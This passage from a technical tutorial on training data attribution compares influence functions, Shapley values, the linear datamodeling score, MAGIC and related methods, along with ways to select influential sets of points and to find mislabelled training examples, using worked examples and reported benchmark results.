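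| Point | Change in *f*(1) from adding it to the other two | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.052 | +0.380 |
| B | +0.129 | +0.168 |
| D | −0.648 | −0.595 |

A has a higher Shapley value than B because A alone would bring *f*(1) to 1. But removing B from the full dataset lowers *f*(1) more than removing A does. The Shapley values add up to the trained classifier's *f*(1) of −0.048, which makes them attractive for dividing a payment among people who supplied data. They are less suitable for predicting the effect of a deletion, because they give datasets of ten points as much total weight as datasets of fifty thousand, and developers who delete data usually keep most of it.

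### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well attribution scores predict the results of retraining. To compute it for one test input, researchers draw random sets of training points of a fixed size, retrain the model without each set, and record the target behaviour. The predicted change for a set is the sum of its points' attribution scores. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and recorded values, which compares only their rankings. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Researchers usually report the average over many test inputs.

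For the three-point classifier, removing one point at a time gives an LDS of 1, since the estimates put A, B and D in the correct order. Removing two at a time gives a different result:

| Points removed | Predicted change in *f*(1) | Rank | True change | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.154 | 1 | −0.202 | 1 |
| A and D | +0.104 | 3 | +0.548 | 2 |
| B and D | +0.050 | 2 | +1.048 | 3 |

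The ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1, so the squared differences add up to 2. For three items, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/(3 × 8) = 0.5. The attribution scores are the same as before, but the LDS is half as large because the test removed more of the data. An LDS therefore means little unless the reader knows how much data the test removed.

A high LDS also doesn't guarantee that the predicted changes have the right size. Removing D alone changes *f*(1) by more than four times the estimate, yet the single-point LDS is perfect. This error matters to a developer who wants to know whether a prediction will flip, though hardly to one who only wants a ranking. Another limitation is that the LDS tests random sets of points, whereas developers would delete the highest-scoring ones. The LDS and a test that removes the highest-scoring points can disagree in either direction. Wang and colleagues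 point out that a single wildly wrong score can ruin the LDS, because it enters the sum for every set that includes the point, whereas a list of the top 500 would contain only one bad entry.

Measuring the LDS itself takes a lot of computation. For their image classifier, Wang and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of 100 random subsets, 5,000 in total, to average out the randomness of training.

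### The dispute over influence functions in deep networks

Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes in a small convolutional network's loss over the 100 most influential training points, even though training had not converged and the Hessian needed damping. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Their accuracy varied from one test input to another and depended on details of training such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

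The network that Koh and Liang tested had only 2,616 weights and was trained on a tenth of the usual digit images. After removing a point, they continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch. A high correlation under those conditions shows that influence functions can predict how an existing network would adjust to losing a point. A new network with different starting weights may adjust differently.

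Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) made this distinction precise in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* According to Wang and colleagues' summary of their analysis, two large sources of error are the assumption that retraining starts from the final weights and the original training's failure to converge. Influence functions do approximate the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the trained network changes when one edits it to raise its loss on the chosen point, while penalising changes to its weights and to its predictions on the training data.

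This is a serious limitation for a developer who plans to delete data and retrain. A high score may mean that the current network relies on a photograph, even though a network retrained without it would learn the same thing from other photographs. The scores may still be useful to a developer who only wants to know what the current network relies on.

The leave-one-out test is an unreliable measure of accuracy, however. Random differences between runs often hide the effect of one point, so even a perfect estimate would correlate weakly with the results of single retraining runs. Tests that remove larger groups and average over several runs, as the LDS usually does, are a fairer way to evaluate influence functions.

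Wang and colleagues found that inaccurate inverses also caused some of the poor results. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and improves it iteratively. Each step multiplies the current answer by the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, compares the result with the gradient it should have produced, and uses EK-FAC to correct the difference. Because EK-FAC already has roughly the right curvature in each direction, the flat directions no longer slow convergence. ASTRA usually converged in under 200 steps, whereas LiSSA can need thousands.

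On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, ASTRA's scores reached an LDS of 0.6 when averaged over several networks, against 0.25 for EK-FAC. A single network gave about 0.5 on many of the other datasets. In experiments on digits and clothing, the LDS fell when only the high-curvature directions were kept, so the flat directions that early stopping and damping suppress contain much of the useful information. Averaging over networks helped much more than a better inverse alone on the clothing photographs, where Wang and colleagues suspect that the randomness of training was the main obstacle.

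These results weaken the case that influence functions are useless in deep networks, but they don't show that the formula accurately predicts the outcome of retraining. With an LDS of 0.6, the formula still ranks many random subsets in the wrong order, and a better estimate of the inverse Hessian can't correct for weights that never reached a minimum.

### Differentiating through the training run

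Unrolled differentiation calculates how the final weights would change if one point counted slightly less in every training step that used it. Unlike influence functions, it doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. Each step that uses the point changes the weights slightly, and later steps carry that change forward. In a direction with curvature *h*, each later step of size η multiplies the change by 1 − η*h*. If η*h* is 0.1, only 0.5% of the change remains after 50 steps, but if η*h* is 0.001, 95% remains. A point's influence can therefore depend on when training last used it, which the influence function formula can't represent.

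Following every training step in this way used to take too much computation for large networks. SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, approximates the process by dividing training into a few segments (three in its experiments) and treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each segment.

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC computes the derivative exactly. It starts with the gradient of the target behaviour with respect to the final weights and works backwards through training. At each step, it reloads that step's weights and batch and calculates, for each point in the batch, how the target would change if that point had counted slightly more. It then converts the gradient into one with respect to the weights before that step and moves to the previous step. A point's score is the sum of its contributions over all steps. Storing every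 intermediate version of the network would take too much memory, so MAGIC stores a few and recomputes the others as needed.

The LDS of 0.96 that Ilyas and Engstrom reported on CIFAR-10 seems to be near the top of the range. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* repeated the test with ten random seeds and a network of ten million weights. MAGIC's average LDS was 0.91 for removing a random 1% of the training data and 0.78 for removing 5%. The decline is expected because MAGIC uses a linear approximation around the full dataset, which becomes less accurate as more data is removed.

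MAGIC also requires a smooth training procedure, in which small changes to a training point's weight have steady, predictable effects. Many standard procedures aren't smooth. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the backward calculation, modifies them so that they are. As a simple alternative, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out whatever the network learned from each photograph in those early steps, which may be a problem if the developer has to remove all of a photograph's influence.

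MAGIC keeps the random choices of the original run, so a developer who wants the average effect over new runs has to train several networks and average their scores, which takes several times as much compute.

For one test input, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the network. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC in that case. But MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of test inputs, while that of TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows, so MAGIC would lose its advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 test inputs.

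A developer who can express the fault as a single number needs only one backward pass. Differentiation is linear, so one pass gives exact scores for any weighted sum of targets, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* explains. To repair a classifier that gets 500 photographs wrong, a developer could use the average loss over all 500 as the target and run one pass. Scoring each photograph separately would take 500 passes.

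If separate scores are necessary, SPELL, a method from the same paper, estimates them from fewer, well-chosen sums. For 500 test photographs and a random 1% removal, it reached an LDS of 0.34 with 50 backward passes and 0.45 with 100, far below MAGIC's 0.91 with all 500. A related method, MAGE, recovered the full table of scores to within 16% with 100 passes, but its LDS was only 0.34. MAGE concentrates on the test photographs with the largest scores, which account for most of the total error, whereas the LDS weights every photograph equally.

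The LDS figures for MAGIC and ASTRA don't show which is better, because the tests were so different. For ASTRA, Wang and colleagues used only 3,072 CIFAR-10 photographs, removed half of them at a time, took the margin as the target and averaged over new training runs. For MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom used all 50,000, removed 1%, took the loss as the target and repeated the same run. The MAGIC test is easier for a linear estimate because it removes so little data and involves no randomness between runs. Comparisons within each experiment are fair, and in both, EK-FAC did much worse than the new method.

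| Method | Trained models needed | What the score estimates | Best reported accuracy on an image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 1 | A small edit to the existing network | LDS 0.25, removing 50% (Wang and colleagues) |
| Influence functions with ASTRA | 1, or several to average | A small edit to the existing network | LDS 0.6, removing 50%, averaged over several networks (Wang and colleagues) |
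| TracIn | 1, with saved checkpoints | The point's direct effect on the test loss during training | LDS below ASTRA's in most tests (Wang and colleagues) |
| TRAK | Several | Removal from a linear approximation of the network, averaged over runs | LDS of at most 0.25, removing 1% (Ilyas and Engstrom) |
| Datamodels | Up to 300,000 | The average effect of including the point in a random subset | Over 90% of chosen removals flipped the prediction (Ilyas and colleagues) |
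| Data Shapley | Thousands or more | The average effect of adding the point to datasets of every size | Not designed to predict removal from the full dataset |
| MAGIC | 1, plus a backward pass per target | The same training run without the point | LDS 0.96, removing 1% (Ilyas and Engstrom); 0.91 over ten seeds (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*) |
| SPELL | 1, plus a chosen number of backward passes | The same training run without the point | LDS 0.45, removing 1%, with 100 passes for 500 photographs (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*) |

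## From individual scores to a set of points

The *k* points with the highest attribution scores aren't always the set of at most *k* points with the largest group effect. Hu and colleagues prove that the two sets can differ even in linear regression, where influence functions should work best. Some individual scores may be inaccurate, or all of them may be accurate but not account for how the points act together.

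### Two copies of the same mistake

Suppose that the training data for the three-point classifier contained a second copy of D, the mislabelled point at *x* = 4. Training would then give

θ = (1 + 2 − 4 − 4) / (1 + 4 + 16 + 16) = −5/37 ≈ −0.135,

so the classifier would still wrongly answer −1 at *x* = 1.

| Copies of D removed | Sum of first-order scores | True change in *f*(1) | *f*(1) after retraining |
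|---|---|---|---|
| One | +0.050 | +0.088 | −0.048 |
| Both | +0.099 | +0.735 | +0.600 |

Removing both copies changes *f*(1) 8.4 times as much as removing one, because a single copy is enough to keep the answer wrong. The sum of their scores predicts a change of only 0.099, which would leave *f*(1) at −0.036 and the answer still wrong, but removing both copies flips the answer. Sorting by score picks the right two points, since A and B both have negative scores, but a developer who relied on the predicted change might never try removing them.

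### Leverage and rescaled scores

Part of the shortfall arises because first-order scores don't account for leverage. Each copy of D has a leverage *h* of 16/37, so dividing its score by 1 − *h* raises it from 0.050 to the true value of 0.088.

Hu and colleagues prove that leaving out this factor can put the wrong point first, using training data in which every label fits a linear rule exactly, except for two points with different leverage. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, with 1,000 points drawn around a line with slope −1 and one outlier at *x* = *y* = 1,000,000. The outlier pulled the fitted slope to nearly +1, so the line passed almost exactly through it. Its error and score were therefore tiny, and the first-order method selected an ordinary point instead.

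Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, restore the missing factor by dividing each point's score by 1 − *h* before adding the scores. This takes hardly any extra time for linear models. In logistic regression, the leverage *h* is *p*(1 − *p*) times a measure of how unusual the point's features are, where *p* is the predicted probability. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at 99% confidence, the correction matters most for points the classifier is unsure about.

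The tests used logistic regressions for images, emails and sounds, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points. The plain sums usually fell short of the true effect, while the rescaled sums were close to it in most cases. The difference was largest when the model had many weights for each training point. In least squares without regularisation, the leverages add up to the number of weights, so a model with 2,048 weights and 9,600 training points has an average leverage of 0.21.

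Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, built 1,700 groups of training points for each of five datasets, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. Most groups were made up of similar points, so that removing them would change the model a lot. The summed scores usually understated the effects but ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest this is because most points in such datasets need about the same correction. Scores that are all too small by the same factor still give the right order, but the order can be wrong when the factors differ, as it was in their own test on a classifier of cats and dogs.

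A developer also needs more than a good ranking of ready-made groups, because searching for a set favours extreme points, where the first-order score is least reliable.

Rescaling corrects for each point's own leverage but does not account for interactions between points. For the two copies of D, it predicts a change of 0.175, which is enough to predict the flip but less than a quarter of the true change. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the error, measured against a Newton step, grows at most with the square of the number of points removed, provided that no two points overlap too much. A Newton step is an estimate that recomputes the Hessian without the removed points and is exact for least squares. For random data with *n* points and *d* weights, the guarantee is useful when *k* is well below *n*/√*d*. With 50,000 points and 2,048 weights, that is about 1,100, ignoring constants. Exact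 duplicates overlap completely, so the guarantee is of little use for them.

### Amplification and cancellation

Hu and colleagues work out the interaction between two points exactly for least-squares regression. Let *A*ᵢ be the true effect of removing point *i* alone. The effect of removing *i* and *j* together is

[(1 − *h*ᵢ)(1 − *h*ⱼ)(*A*ᵢ + *A*ⱼ) + *h*ᵢⱼ*C*] / [(1 − *h*ᵢ)(1 − *h*ⱼ) − *h*ᵢⱼ²].

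The cross-leverage *h*ᵢⱼ measures how much the two points overlap. In the one-weight classifier, it is *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ divided by the sum of all the squared *x* values. The term *C* combines each point's position with the other point's error. If the cross-leverage is zero, the formula reduces to *A*ᵢ + *A*ⱼ, so simple addition is correct.

Otherwise, the cross-leverage makes the denominator smaller, which enlarges the effect. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. It is easiest to see with *c* identical copies of a point, where

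effect of removing all *c* copies / effect of removing one = *c*(1 − *h*) / (1 − *ch*).

With *c* = 2 and *h* = 16/37, this gives the 8.4 from the example. For ten copies with a leverage of 0.001 each, the ratio is 10.1, so adding the separate effects is nearly right. For 500 such copies, the ratio is 999, about twice the 500 that addition gives. Amplification can therefore be serious in a large dataset even if every point has little leverage, as long as enough points are alike. Planted examples that share a trigger can reinforce one another in the same way.

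Amplification can also make the sort select the wrong points. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 points around a line with slope −1 and added a cluster of ten far to the right, which raised the overall slope to 0.52. Removing the cluster brings the slope back to −0.99, but removing any one of the ten has a modest effect while the other nine remain. Both the first-order sort and a sort by exact leave-one-out effects selected a mixture of cluster points and ordinary ones as the best ten to remove, and the slope was still positive after refitting without them.

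Cancellation occurs when removing a set has less effect than removing only part of it. Two points may each have a positive effect when removed alone, so sorting by score selects both. But after the model is refitted without the more influential point, the other may move the prediction in the direction the developer wants, so removing it as well undoes some of the repair. Hu and colleagues prove that whenever two points have any cross-leverage, sorting by exact leave-one-out effects fails in this way for some choice of errors and test input. They also question using the LDS to compare attribution methods, since it too adds up scores.

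One remedy is to estimate the interactions. In least-squares regression, the exact group effect is an infinite series whose first term is the sum of the first-order scores and whose later terms account for leverage and overlap. For the two copies of D, the series is 0.099 + 0.086 + 0.074 + …, which sums to 0.735. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term to the first-order one. In the version that Hu and colleagues give for linear regression, the estimate for the two copies is 0.185, which is better than 0.099 but still far too small.

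With second-order influence, the developer can no longer choose points just by sorting their individual scores, because each pair of points has a score too. The task is to choose the *k* points that maximise the total of the individual and pair scores. Basu and colleagues make this manageable by allowing fractional choices, such as 0.3 of a point, and improving them step by step with gradients.

For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the second-order estimates correlated better with the results of retraining than the first-order estimates did, especially for large groups. When the group contained more than 36% of the training data, the gain in correlation was almost always above 40%, but most developers would delete much smaller groups. The gain was slight for small random groups and at least 15% for single-class groups of every size. In a network with two hidden layers, neither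 the first-order nor the second-order estimates correlated significantly with the true effects.

Basu and colleagues tested the selection method only on synthetic data and judged the chosen groups by the second-order estimate itself. The chosen groups scored higher than those from a simple sort, as expected from a method that maximises that estimate. Their higher scores are therefore only weak evidence that removing those groups would have changed a retrained model more.

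### Removing points one at a time

The adaptive greedy method removes the highest-scoring point, refits the model, and computes new scores for the remaining points. It repeats these steps until it has removed *k* points or no remaining point has a positive score.

In the original three-point example, removing one point at a time and refitting after each removal finds the best pair, D and B, which sorting by score misses. This method removes D first. After refitting, A's score is −0.08 and B's is +0.08, so it removes B next. In the version with two copies of D, removing one copy and refitting raises the other's score from 0.050 to 0.154, which is enough to predict the flip.

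Hu and colleagues prove that the method finds the best set of at most two points in their cancellation setting, if that set includes the point with the largest individual effect. The condition is necessary because the method never puts a point back. If an isolated outlier has the largest individual effect, but a cluster of similar points would have a larger effect together, the method removes the outlier first and can then no longer reach the best set.

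In their experiments, the adaptive method still beat the simple sort. They computed sets for 50 test inputs on each of three tasks: a linear regression on the strength of concrete, a logistic regression on about 3,200 records of simulated waveforms, and a small network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits. For every *k* they tried, the adaptive method had a larger average effect after retraining and won on more test inputs. With the network, its share of wins varied between random seeds, but it stayed ahead overall. A synthetic regression with two clusters of 50 points showed where the advantage came from. The two methods did about equally well until *k* reached 50, the size of one cluster, after which the adaptive method did clearly better.

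To shorten the network experiment, Hu and colleagues removed five points per step instead of one and continued training from the previous weights rather than starting again. They also averaged over five networks to reduce noise. With *k* = 50, the experiment still took about 28 hours for 50 test inputs. Removing 500 photographs from CIFAR-10 at five per step would take 100 steps, and so 500 rounds of training across the five networks, for each target behaviour. That may be practical for a single repair, but not for explaining thousands of predictions. The result also comes from a small network on an easy dataset, so it doesn't show that the advantage would persist in a deep network.

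For linear regression, Huang and colleagues are more optimistic about the adaptive method. Of all the approximations they compared, only the version that uses exact leave-one-out effects passed every test, finding the cluster of ten points, for example. They could make it fail only with artificial data. This doesn't contradict the proof of failure, because Hu and colleagues look for the best set, while Huang and colleagues only want to know whether *some* small set reverses a conclusion. For that purpose, a set of three that does so is nearly as informative as a set of two.

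### Exact search in a special case

For one kind of model, the best set is now easy to find. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, start from the fact that in least-squares regression with one weight, the effect of removing a set *S* is a ratio:

change in θ = (sum of *w*ᵢ over *S*) / (*T* − sum of *c*ᵢ over *S*).

Here *w*ᵢ is *x*ᵢ(*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ), *c*ᵢ is *x*ᵢ², and *T* is the sum of *c*ᵢ over all the training points. A set can have a large effect because its points pull hard on the weight (a large numerator) or because little data remains to constrain the weight (a small denominator). The numerator and denominator are each additive, though the ratio is not. The search starts with a guess η for the best ratio, gives each point the score *w*ᵢ + η*c*ᵢ, takes the top *k*, and uses the ratio for that set as the next η. It repeats this until the set stops changing.

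The original three-point classifier shows the steps for *k* = 2:

| Guess η | Score of A | Score of B | Score of D | Top two | Their true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.05 | −2.19 | 3.24 | A and D | 0.548 |
| 0.548 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 12.00 | B and D | 1.048 |
| 1.048 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 20.00 | B and D | 1.048 |

The first round is an ordinary sort and picks the wrong pair. The second round finds the right pair, and the third confirms it. In tests small enough to check every set, the search always found the best set. It took under 200 milliseconds to choose 100,000 points out of a million, and never needed more than six rounds in the main speed tests.

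The method works only if the effect has this ratio form and the denominator is positive for every set of size *k*. One weight in a larger regression qualifies if the developer first subtracts what the other variables explain and keeps that adjustment fixed. Logistic regressions and neural networks qualify only with a linear approximation, so few developers could use the search directly to repair a classifier.

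It is useful for checking faster methods, though. Konrad and Kuschnig applied it to seven randomised trials of microcredit and found that the adaptive method often came close to the largest possible effect while choosing different points. In one direction of the Mongolian trial, the best set changed abruptly as *k* grew, and the adaptive method chose worse sets from then on. A slightly different set may not matter to a developer who only wants to change the target behaviour, but it matters more if the developer plans to read the chosen points to learn what went wrong.

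### The smallest set that flips a prediction

To correct a single wrong answer, a developer can set *k*, the number of points to remove, to however many are needed to flip that prediction. The basic algorithm of Yang and colleagues adds points to the set in order of estimated effect until their combined estimated effect is enough to flip the prediction. It reports failure if the training data runs out first.

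The refined algorithm then adjusts the weights as if that set had been removed, re-estimates the effects of the points in it, and looks for a smaller set among them. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 passes on average. The results below are for logistic regressions whose inputs were word counts or the output of BERT, a neural language model.

| Task and input | Average size, basic | Average size, refined | Set found (refined) | Flip after retraining |
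|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, word counts | 247 | 151 | 78% | 78% |
| Movie reviews, BERT | 484 | 303 | 79% | 72% |
| Essays, word counts | 352 | 134 | 12% | 11% |
| Essays, BERT | 484 | 135 | 9% | 8% |
| Emotions, word counts | 500 | 345 | 91% | 91% |
| Emotions, BERT | 524 | 327 | 83% | 71% |
| Hate speech, word counts | 808 | 415 | 67% | 60% |
| Hate speech, BERT | 546 | 239 | 53% | 44% |
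| Tweets, word counts | 345 | 177 | 99% | 91% |
| Tweets, BERT | 858 | 569 | 90% | 68% |

Both percentages are shares of all test inputs, so dividing one by the other gives the success rate among the sets the algorithm found, which was at least 90% with word counts and between 76% and 91% with BERT. The refined sets were a third to almost three-quarters smaller than the basic ones, so the basic algorithm often deletes many more points than necessary.

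Either algorithm can report failure even when there is a set of points whose removal would flip the answer. In the example with two copies of D, the positive scores add up to only 0.099, so the basic algorithm would run out of points and report failure, even though removing two points flips the answer. The refined algorithm would fail too, because it can only shrink a set that the basic one has found. When an algorithm does return a set, that set may not be the smallest or the only one that would work.

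The size of the set still gives some indication of how fragile a prediction is. Yang and colleagues found that flipping a confident prediction usually required removing more training points, but in many cases removing a fairly small set would have been enough.

### Whether the influence is unusual

Every dataset has a most influential set, even if all its points are sound. A developer who searches through billions of sets will find one whose large effect is partly due to chance. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) offers a significance test that accounts for the search.

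The test sets the suspected points aside, divides the rest of the data into blocks, and finds the most influential set in each block. It then fits a probability distribution to the effects of these sets and calculates how likely ordinary sampling variation is to produce an effect as large as that of the suspected points. The right distribution depends on the data and the size of the set. If the set is small and the features or errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, very large effects can arise naturally and the test has to allow for them. Extreme effects are much rarer for sets that grow with the dataset, or for data without heavy tails.

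The test's results are sometimes counterintuitive. In a dataset on law students, removing 77 people turned one negative coefficient positive, but the change was within normal variation according to the test. Removing a different set of 17 people only brought the coefficient closer to zero, yet the test showed this change to be excessive (*p* = 0.019). In measurements of 1,295 sparrows, a clear relation between head size and leg length appeared only after one bird was removed. Someone had probably entered two of its measurements in the wrong columns.

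Konrad and Kuschnig recommend investigating a flagged set before deleting it, since it may reflect a real subgroup that the model handles badly. The test covers only linear regression, so its *p*-values don't apply to a deep network, but the reasoning behind it does. Removing a set of points may correct a prediction even when all of them are accurate, so the correction isn't evidence that the points were bad.

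### Choosing *k*

To correct one wrong prediction, the developer can choose the smallest set of training points whose removal flips it, and confirm the flip by retraining without them. If the prediction doesn't flip, the summed scores overstated the effect, and removing a slightly larger set may work. Ilyas and colleagues added 20% to their estimates of the set size for this reason.

If the fault affects many inputs, trying several set sizes is safer. The developer might compute sets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 points, retrain without each set, and compare the target behaviour and overall accuracy. A sensible *k* is around the point where the target behaviour stops improving or accuracy starts to fall. The test inputs used to choose *k* shouldn't also be used to measure the final result, because the choice will be partly fitted to them.

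In their 2026 paper, Konrad and Kuschnig recommend reporting the largest effect over a range of *k*, in both directions. A big jump at small *k* means a few points are responsible, while a gradual rise means the influence is spread over many. If the chosen points change sharply from one size to the next, the best sets aren't nested, and a method that only adds points may have chosen the wrong points.

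Huang and colleagues by default remove at most 1% of the data, which would be 500 photographs in CIFAR-10. That limit comes from checks on whether a small part of a study's data determines its conclusion, and has no special significance for repairs. If 5% of the labels are wrong, removing 1% of the data can't remove them all.

The developer should retrain at least once without the chosen set, whichever method selected it. Huang and colleagues point out that the additive methods can fail in two ways. They may predict no reversal when removing the points they selected would cause one, or they may select the wrong points. Retraining reveals the first error. For the second, the developer can try the adaptive method, or group near-duplicates and test the removal of each group as a whole.

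## Removing mislabelled examples

Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, cite estimates that between 8% and 20% of the labels in real datasets are wrong. Checking 50,000 labels by hand is slow, so a developer can use attribution scores to decide which ones to check or delete. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside a small trusted set of examples with verified labels, and keep it out of training.
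2. Train the classifier on the remaining data, wrong labels included.
3. Choose a target behaviour on the trusted set, such as the average loss, and score each training point by how much it harms that behaviour.
4. Inspect the worst-scoring points and correct their labels, or simply delete them.
5. Retrain from scratch, and measure accuracy on test data that played no part in the scoring.

Training on a photograph of a truck labelled "cat" makes the classifier more likely to call trucks cats, which raises its loss on photographs of trucks with trusted labels. The mislabelled photograph should therefore get a bad attribution score.

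In 2017, Koh and Liang tested an early method for finding mislabelled examples without a trusted set. They randomly mislabelled some training points, then ranked the points by self-influence, the estimated effect of each point on the model's own loss for that point. Most later experiments copy this design because researchers who plant the errors can count how many they find using a ranking.

### Three choices behind every score

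According to Li and colleagues, an influence score is only meaningful once three things are fixed, which together they call its specification:

- **Behaviour:** the number whose change the score estimates, which is the target behaviour.
- **Intervention:** what happens to the training point, such as removing it or giving it more weight.
- **Training process:** how the model responds, for instance through full retraining or one extra gradient step.

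The influence of a point is the average difference in behaviour between the model produced by an intervention and the current model. For the leave-one-out effect, the intervention is to remove the point and retrain the model. For influence functions, it is to change the point's weight by a tiny amount and slightly readjust the existing model.

To keep estimation error out of the comparison, Li and colleagues used the clothing classifier mentioned earlier, a logistic regression trained on 20,000 FashionMNIST photographs. They ranked 1,000 candidate training points for each test photograph, changing one part of the specification at a time. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

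| Part changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Overlap of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.75 | 93% |
| Behaviour | Loss and correct-class logit | 0.41 | 79% |
| Intervention | Removal and a very small extra weight | 0.98 | 94% |
| Intervention | Removal and a large extra weight | 0.77 | 59% |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.96 | 91% |
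| Training process | One gradient step and readjustment with the inverse Hessian | 0.04 | 38% |

A τ of 0.41 means that the two rankings put about 70% of pairs in the same order. The top of the list is more stable than the rest. Even where τ is nearly zero, the two lists share 38% of their top 50 points, compared with 5% expected by chance. Low agreement is therefore somewhat less of a problem for a developer who plans to delete only the worst points.

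For a single test photograph, the loss and the ordinary margin give the same ranking, because both depend only on *p*, the probability of the correct class. This no longer holds when the developer adds up results over a trusted set. A small change in a photograph's margin changes its loss by 1 − *p* times as much. With the loss as the target, a trusted photograph that the classifier gets right with 99% confidence therefore counts for a fiftieth as much as one at 50%, so the scores depend mostly on the hard photographs.

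### The CIFAR-10 test

Li and colleagues then tested the full procedure on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 45,000 photographs, about 9,000 of which had a random wrong label. The trusted set had another 5,000 photographs, 500 from each class. They compared TracIn, LiSSA and GradSim, which multiplies gradients as TracIn does but uses only the final network. Each method could target the loss, the correct class's logit (the target logit) or the hard margin. The results are averages over three training seeds, with the same wrong labels each time.

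| Score | Target on the trusted set | Precision in top 1% | Precision in top 10% | Change in test accuracy after deleting the top 10% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.194 | 0.197 | −1.67 |
| Feature similarity | None | 0.246 | 0.219 | −2.70 |
| GradSim | Loss | 0.843 | 0.511 | +0.62 |
| GradSim | Target logit | 0.995 | 0.389 | −0.45 |
| GradSim | Hard margin | 0.899 | 0.514 | +0.24 |
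| TracIn | Loss | 0.810 | 0.537 | +1.06 |
| TracIn | Target logit | 0.970 | 0.831 | +3.20 |
| TracIn | Hard margin | 0.902 | 0.704 | +2.23 |
| LiSSA | Loss | 0.964 | 0.651 | +1.40 |
| LiSSA | Target logit | 0.995 | 0.492 | +0.11 |
| LiSSA | Hard margin | 0.992 | 0.781 | +2.21 |

Precision is the share of selected points whose labels are wrong. Feature similarity alone did about as well as chance. When Li and colleagues added the gradient of the training loss, which depends on the label, precision in the top 10% roughly doubled to 0.43.

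With TracIn, switching from the loss to the target logit raised precision in the top 10% from 0.537 to 0.831. The top 10% is 4,500 photographs, so deleting those ranked highest with the target logit removed about 3,740 wrong labels and 760 correct ones, and the share of wrong labels in the remaining data fell from 20% to 13%. With the loss, almost half of the deleted photographs had correct labels, and the share fell only to 16%. The target logit would also help someone correcting labels by hand, who would find about 3,740 errors in 4,500 checks instead of the roughly 18,700 needed when checking photographs at random.

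The best target also depends on how many points the developer plans to remove. GradSim with the target logit was almost perfect in the top 1% but the worst of the nine combinations in the top 10%.

The accuracy figures are less precise than they look because Li and colleagues retrained only once per seed. Every deletion of the top 1% lowered accuracy, which they attribute to the instability of such a small selection. That can't fully explain why deleting a random 1% lowered accuracy the most, by 2.58 points, while deleting a random 10% lowered it by only 1.67. Removing 450 random photographs out of 45,000 should hardly matter, so something else about retraining probably moved the results by a point or two. TracIn's gain of 3.20 points is still convincing because it varied little between seeds and was almost five points better than random deletion of the same size.

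### Choosing the target

The best target depended on the attribution method. For TracIn, the target logit was best at all five noise levels, from 5% to 40% wrong labels, and on all four networks. For LiSSA, the loss, which is the usual default, was best when 5% or 10% of the labels were wrong, and the hard margin was best from 20% upwards.

Some methods also failed on particular networks. On MobileNetV2, LiSSA was barely better than chance whichever target it used, and on VGG-19, feature similarity beat both LiSSA and GradSim. TracIn with the target logit remained accurate on all four networks.

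A developer should therefore compare several targets before deleting anything. They can inspect the hundred top-ranked examples under each target and count the wrong labels. They can also plant a few hundred wrong labels, retrain, and see which target ranks them highest, though planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

All of these scores depend on the trusted set, which in this experiment held 5,000 verified photographs, a ninth of the size of the training set. The developer could have used those photographs for training instead. Li and colleagues kept the set's size fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how well a few hundred verified examples would work.

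### Scores without a trusted set

Self-influence doesn't require verified labels. If a photograph's label agrees with those of similar photographs, the network would predict it well even without training on that photograph, so removing the photograph hardly changes its loss. If the label is wrong, similar photographs have different labels and the network can learn the wrong one only from that photograph, so removing it raises its loss more.

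Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the images in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits in this way, without adding any wrong labels, and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. In a test where 20% of the labels were wrong, *f-INE* found that self-influence scores from TracIn recovered more of the errors than those from influence functions or TRAK.

A high self-influence can also mean that a point is unusual but correct. In the three-point classifier, the first-order self-influence of D, the mislabelled point, is 0.50, against 0.23 for B and 0.05 for A. If D had its correct label, its self-influence would fall to 0.08, but that would still be four times the new value for A or B, because D lies so far out. A developer who deletes the points with the highest self-influence without checking them may remove rare, valuable examples.

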